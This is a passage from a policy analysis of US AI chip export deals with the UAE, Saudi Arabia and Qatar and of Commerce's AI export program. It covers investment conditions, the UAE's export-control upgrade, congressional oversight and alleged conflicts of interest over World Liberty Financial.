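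Chavez goes further and proposes publishing a framework of priority markets, based on evidence such as Chinese lending, telecom networks and use of Chinese models. Companies would then know which markets take priority, but Chinese competitors could also use the framework to decide where to concentrate, a risk that Chavez does not discuss.

### The first 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications to the program by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said that was three times the department's estimate, as reported in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

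A large number of applications shows that companies value the program's benefits, but not that they need them. A company that expected to make all its sales without help would still have good reason to apply, because applying costs little compared with a large foreign contract, and approval brings publicity and faster license review.

On November 16, 2026, Commerce designated 33 packages, or 42 percent of the applications. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 anchor companies, several of which lead more than one package. The anchor companies include Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

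These companies are established exporters. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Such a company may need help in a particular country, but it generally does not need the US government to introduce it to foreign customers.

The list of leaders fits the critics' prediction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Commerce's rules require the anchor to have experience selling abroad, so large exporters were always likely to lead. Smaller companies can still join as members. The prediction was also mainly about countries, and the list does not show where the companies will sell. Microsoft, for example, might need help selling in Kenya, but it could also use its package in Germany, where it needs none.

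The five named leaders mostly sell software, cloud services and security. If the other packages are similar, the program will involve fewer giant data centers than the Gulf deals and more services that run on existing ones. That would make it easier to repeat in countries without much capital. It would also make public finance less important, since a ministry can pay for a cloud service month by month.

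According to Prokerala's report, a designation gives a consortium access to government support but does not award an export contract. The report names no foreign buyer for any of the packages. Less than three weeks had passed by early December, far too little time for a government to choose and sign a large technology contract, so the absence of sales is almost no guide to the program's chances.

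A staff shortage may become a more immediate problem. Officials had already warned in July that Commerce and the State Department lacked the people for their growing commercial work. American diplomats now have 33 packages to offer, and applications for single deals opened on November 30. If embassies have time to promote only a few of them, they will probably start with well-known companies and willing customers.

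Additionality should be easier to judge when an application covers a single deal, because Commerce could ask what is blocking the sale and later check whether its support removed the obstacle. Chavez also wants the department to publish its reasons for each designation, without confidential business details. Otherwise, outsiders can count the contracts that designated companies sign but will have little way to tell which ones needed the government's help.

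## What precedent the Gulf agreements set

A precedent here means an expectation that later partners or administrations can invoke, not a legal obligation for the United States to repeat the Gulf agreements. Another government can point to what the UAE received and ask for the same, and a future president can cite Trump's deals to justify similar ones. Policymakers can choose whether to copy the agreements as a template, but they may have to deal with the precedent even if they regret the original decision.

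Even a nonbinding agreement can serve this purpose. Lutnick told the Senate in June 2025 that the UAE agreement was not legally binding. Thirteen months later, BIS cited it in the Federal Register (2026) as part of the background to the UAE's move to Country Group A:5.

### Chips in exchange for investment

Matching investment came closer than any other Gulf term to becoming a general rule. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a draft regulation that would have covered chip exports worldwide and placed greater requirements on larger installations.

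| Chips in the installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented linking them into a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits from US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

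Accounts of the top level differ. RANE's *U.S. White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026) puts it at several hundred thousand chips and says it requires both security promises and "matching" investments.

Either version would have called for investment only for projects as large as the biggest Gulf plans. The 35,000 chips that Commerce licensed for Humain in November 2025 would have needed government assurances, which the administration already required from Saudi Arabia. The planned South Korean data center, with perhaps 125,000 chips, might also have needed inspections.

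The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules. It said it would follow the pattern of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States, and spoke of "formalizing that approach". This endorses the Gulf deals as a guide for later policy more clearly than anything officials said about the export program.

But Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, barely a week after it became public, and an administration official called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, had told Reuters that the draft could help stop chips from being diverted to China. He objected that a worldwide license requirement was broader than security alone would call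 for and looked like a way to gain leverage over allies.

In November 2026, Commerce repeated the bargain by tying Qatar's chips to an economic partnership that includes investment in the United States. Qatar is the best evidence that the UAE's terms created an expectation, although its partnership dates from the same May 2025 Gulf trip and so was not a new response to the UAE's example.

It is also doubtful how much investment the chip exports bring in. Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports* describes the UAE's pledge as a dollar-for-dollar match worth about $1.4 trillion over ten years, but the chips would cost only about a fifth of that. In the hypothetical $4 billion site used earlier, computing equipment costs $2.8 billion, or about $56,000 for each of 50,000 chips. At that price, importing 500,000 chips a year would cost $28 billion annually and $280 billion over ten years.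 Most of the pledge must therefore have some other basis, as its announcement two months before the chip deal also suggests. Middle East Eye adds that the Gulf pledges are loose and hard to track.

Later partners that want hundreds of thousands of chips can therefore expect Washington to ask for investment, but they have good reason to think that a large announced total will be enough. Countries that need no license have much less reason to expect such a request.

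### Better status through negotiation

In the fall of 2025, American officials reportedly wanted to keep G42 from getting chips directly, and the first license for the UAE included none for the company. G42 received its own license in November and no longer needed one by the following July, so it gained nearly everything it wanted in less than a year.

Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years, but that earlier administrations had worried about the technology's security. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the UAE lobbied the White House, promised matching investment and pointed to India as an example. BIS had moved India to group A:5 in 2018, two years after Washington named it a Major Defense Partner. The UAE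 received the same designation in 2024, so it could present its request as following a US precedent.

Other countries could now cite the UAE in the same way. Just Security expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek a similar arrangement, and doubted that a rule favoring the UAE over Israel and Saudi Arabia could last. By early December 2026, neither country was publicly known to have asked for the UAE's new status. This is only weak evidence that they don't want it, because governments usually make such requests in private and less than five months had passed.

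Israel had tried to negotiate an exemption before. In early 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the Diffusion Rule's limits on Israel with Lutnick and said afterward that the Americans planned to remove them. The administration did not confirm this, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. Israel avoided the limits in May only because Commerce stopped enforcing the rule for all countries. Since Israel is in group A:6, it normally needs no license for AI chips, and the UAE's status would mainly let Israel use license exceptions more widely for other goods.

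Saudi Arabia has more to gain. The National reported Humain's plan from October 2026 to add up to 84 megawatts of capacity. That plan still depends on export licenses. If BIS moved Saudi Arabia to Country Group A:5 and put Humain on an approved list, the company could buy as many chips as it could afford.

Qatar's agreement is the best test so far of whether the UAE's treatment would become the new standard, and it suggests that it has not. Four months after the UAE's upgrade, Qatar got a limited number of chips under security conditions. Qatar may be at an earlier stage, since the UAE also started with licenses. But the UAE's upgrade followed its support in a war, and a country that has only money to offer may not get the same treatment.

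In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security also began to require licenses for Singapore, which showed that Washington can take existing access away from a friendly country.

### Executive deals with unpublished terms

The administration settled the Gulf purchases without a treaty or a vote in Congress, and it has published few of the terms. Soliman sees the November 2025 licenses as a "regulatory precedent", but another government can learn from them only that approval is possible, because it cannot see what G42 and Humain had to do to get it.

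Commerce could have published its general security standards without revealing anyone's trade secrets. Export licenses are confidential under every administration, partly to protect business information, and the Biden administration did not publish its license for Microsoft's UAE site either, but the Gulf licenses were part of agreements between governments. In October 2025, Chavez urged the administration to turn its separate deals into a framework with formal oversight. The draft rule of March 2026 would have moved toward such a framework by linking the number of chips to particular requirements.

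Congress has little formal role in AI chip exports to the Gulf. The president must notify Congress before a major arms sale, which gives lawmakers time to try to block it. No similar procedure covers the chips, which are civilian goods under the Commerce Department's rules.

Most of the known congressional reaction has come from Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers. They mainly asked for information and investigations:

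- On February 11, 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked Commerce's acting inspector general to investigate whether financial conflicts of interest had influenced the May 2025 plan to export 500,000 chips.
- In June, Senate Democrats alleged that the UAE had received a series of favorable decisions after investing in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026).
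- On August 5, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick about the UAE's upgrade. The letter, from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), mentions reported warnings from Commerce's own staff.
- On August 19, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks also wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, which Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office (2026) published, objects that Commerce had given no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen.

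A congressional minority has little power beyond writing letters. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the senior minority member of a committee that oversees export controls can request licensing information that is not public. Warren used the act in July to demand documents about loopholes in the controls on China, according to a Senate Banking Committee release. If such a request goes unanswered, the minority cannot issue a subpoena on its own.

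The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections changes this. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees in any chamber they control, and can then call hearings and subpoena officials and records. They could also put conditions on Commerce's budget. Changing the UAE's status by law would be much harder, because Trump could veto the bill and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

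The election may already have had some effect. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS released its remote access rule less than two weeks after the vote, amid predictions of intense congressional oversight. Work on the rule had begun long before, so the election can explain at most its timing and perhaps some of its strictness. If subpoenas make the Gulf terms public, future administrations will find it riskier to promise a buyer secrecy.

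### The stake in World Liberty Financial

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan agreed to buy 49 percent of it for $500 million, according to reports that senators cited in a February 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and controls G42.

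A second business connection involves MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a World Liberty digital token worth one dollar, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of such a token typically invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

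| Date | Business connection | American decision on chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's vehicle agrees to buy 49 percent of World Liberty | |
| May 2025 | | Washington and Abu Dhabi agree on a plan for 500,000 chips a year |
| November 2025 | | Commerce licenses up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
| July 2026 | | BIS exempts G42 from licensing and promises to review MGX's applications favorably |

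Senator Warren said in July that Trump had personally made $263 million from the World Liberty deal (*Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, Senate Banking Committee, 2026). If that figure is right, slightly more than half of the purchase price went to the president.

World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Trump said after the midterms that he knew "nothing" about the company, as reported in Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026), an AI-written article on a cryptocurrency news site.

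Sheikh Tahnoon had a financial connection to the president's family before every major chip decision, but the timing doesn't prove that any of those decisions would have been different without the stake. He could have bought it to influence chip policy, to build general goodwill with a new president, or because he expected a Trump-branded cryptocurrency company to make money, and the timing would look the same in each case.

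Other evidence is mixed. Trump's advisers had their own reasons to sell chips to the Gulf, and Humain was licensed for as many chips as G42 on the same day, so a stake in World Liberty was evidently not necessary for a license of that size. G42 also waited ten months after the stake purchase for its first license. But only the UAE got the July upgrade, and BIS singled out MGX for favorable review, though without the exemption it gave G42. The war plausibly explains the UAE's upgrade, but less obviously explains why BIS singled out MGX.

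Internal records would be better evidence than the order of events because they could show what Commerce's staff recommended, who overruled them and why, and whether the decision-makers knew about the stake. The reported staff warnings make those records more important, although officials can reject their staff's advice for legitimate reasons.

The stake that the UAE's national security adviser took in the president's family business can set a precedent even if it did not affect how the United States treated the UAE. Other governments that want chips can see that the UAE received exceptional treatment after the investment, and they may conclude that a similar investment is a sensible precaution, particularly since they have few published criteria to follow instead.

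### Who depends on whom

The Gulf deals make the United States and the Gulf states dependent on each other. According to Lawfare, Washington has the advantage because only American companies can supply advanced chips on this scale. Lawfare recommended that Washington use this advantage to limit Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, get Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services with American ones, and direct Gulf money toward data centers in poorer countries for American cloud providers.

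Just Security argues that the July rule will give the UAE more influence over American AI policy. American companies that take Gulf money or rent Gulf data centers have a reason to oppose restrictions that would anger their partners. Officials who count on large investment pledges have a similar reason.

Each side's influence comes mostly from what it has yet to deliver, because neither Washington nor MGX can easily take back chips already installed or money already spent on a data center in Texas. The Carnegie model assumes that the UAE buys the same number of chips every year and replaces each after four years. Under those assumptions, if American sales stopped, half of the UAE's chips would be due for replacement within two years, and China could not supply enough substitutes.

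A halt in Gulf investment would do less damage to the American industry as a whole. MGX's planned $7 billion for Stargate in the United States is only about 1 percent of what IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026. But a halt would seriously hurt companies such as OpenAI that depend on outside investors. Gulf influence is therefore likely to be strong at a few important companies and much weaker at Amazon or Google.

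The United States and the UAE have each prevailed once so far. In November 2025, the Commerce Department reportedly made the UAE deliver on its investment pledges before approving G42's chips. In July 2026, the UAE got the security conditions lifted without any visible concession on China. The second case is harder to interpret because Washington was also rewarding military support, which is unrelated to investment.

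Disputes in which either the American or the Emirati government gives way would show more about their relative influence than further announcements of cooperation. The next such dispute will probably come when G42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027. The UAE's influence will look stronger if BIS renews the exemption although G42 has not become an American company, and Washington's influence will look stronger if G42 sells a majority to American investors and accepts inspections to keep its access. It would also suggest American influence if the Emirati government moved its TAMM services platform from Tencent's cloud to an American one after a request from Washington.

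### How easily a later administration could change course

A reversal is legally simple. BIS can revoke a license, remove a company from the UAE's approved list or move the country to another group. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual requirement to consult the public first and from most ordinary court review. BIS issued both the July and the November 2026 rules without such consultation.

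A published regulation offers little protection. Trump abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and a Democratic president could abandon the July 2026 rule. Just Security considers the UAE's upgrade vulnerable to changes in Washington's leadership or in regional relationships.

A new license requirement for the whole UAE will become harder to impose in practice as time passes. By January 2029, when the next president takes office, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle may have hundreds of thousands of chips there and customers who rely on them. The requirement would hurt these companies and could put Emirati investment in the United States at risk. A later administration would more likely keep the exemption for American companies and restore the license requirement for G42, which BIS could do by editing the approved list.

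Restoring licenses would give Washington control over G42's next purchases, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would be harder to control. The November rule applies to installed chips when a data center takes on large Chinese customers, and BIS could write similar rules for other uses. But Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about existing data centers "contestable", and American officials would still need Emirati cooperation to find out what happens inside them. If the UAE refused, Washington could stop future chips, spare parts and technical support, but the installed chips would probably keep running for years.
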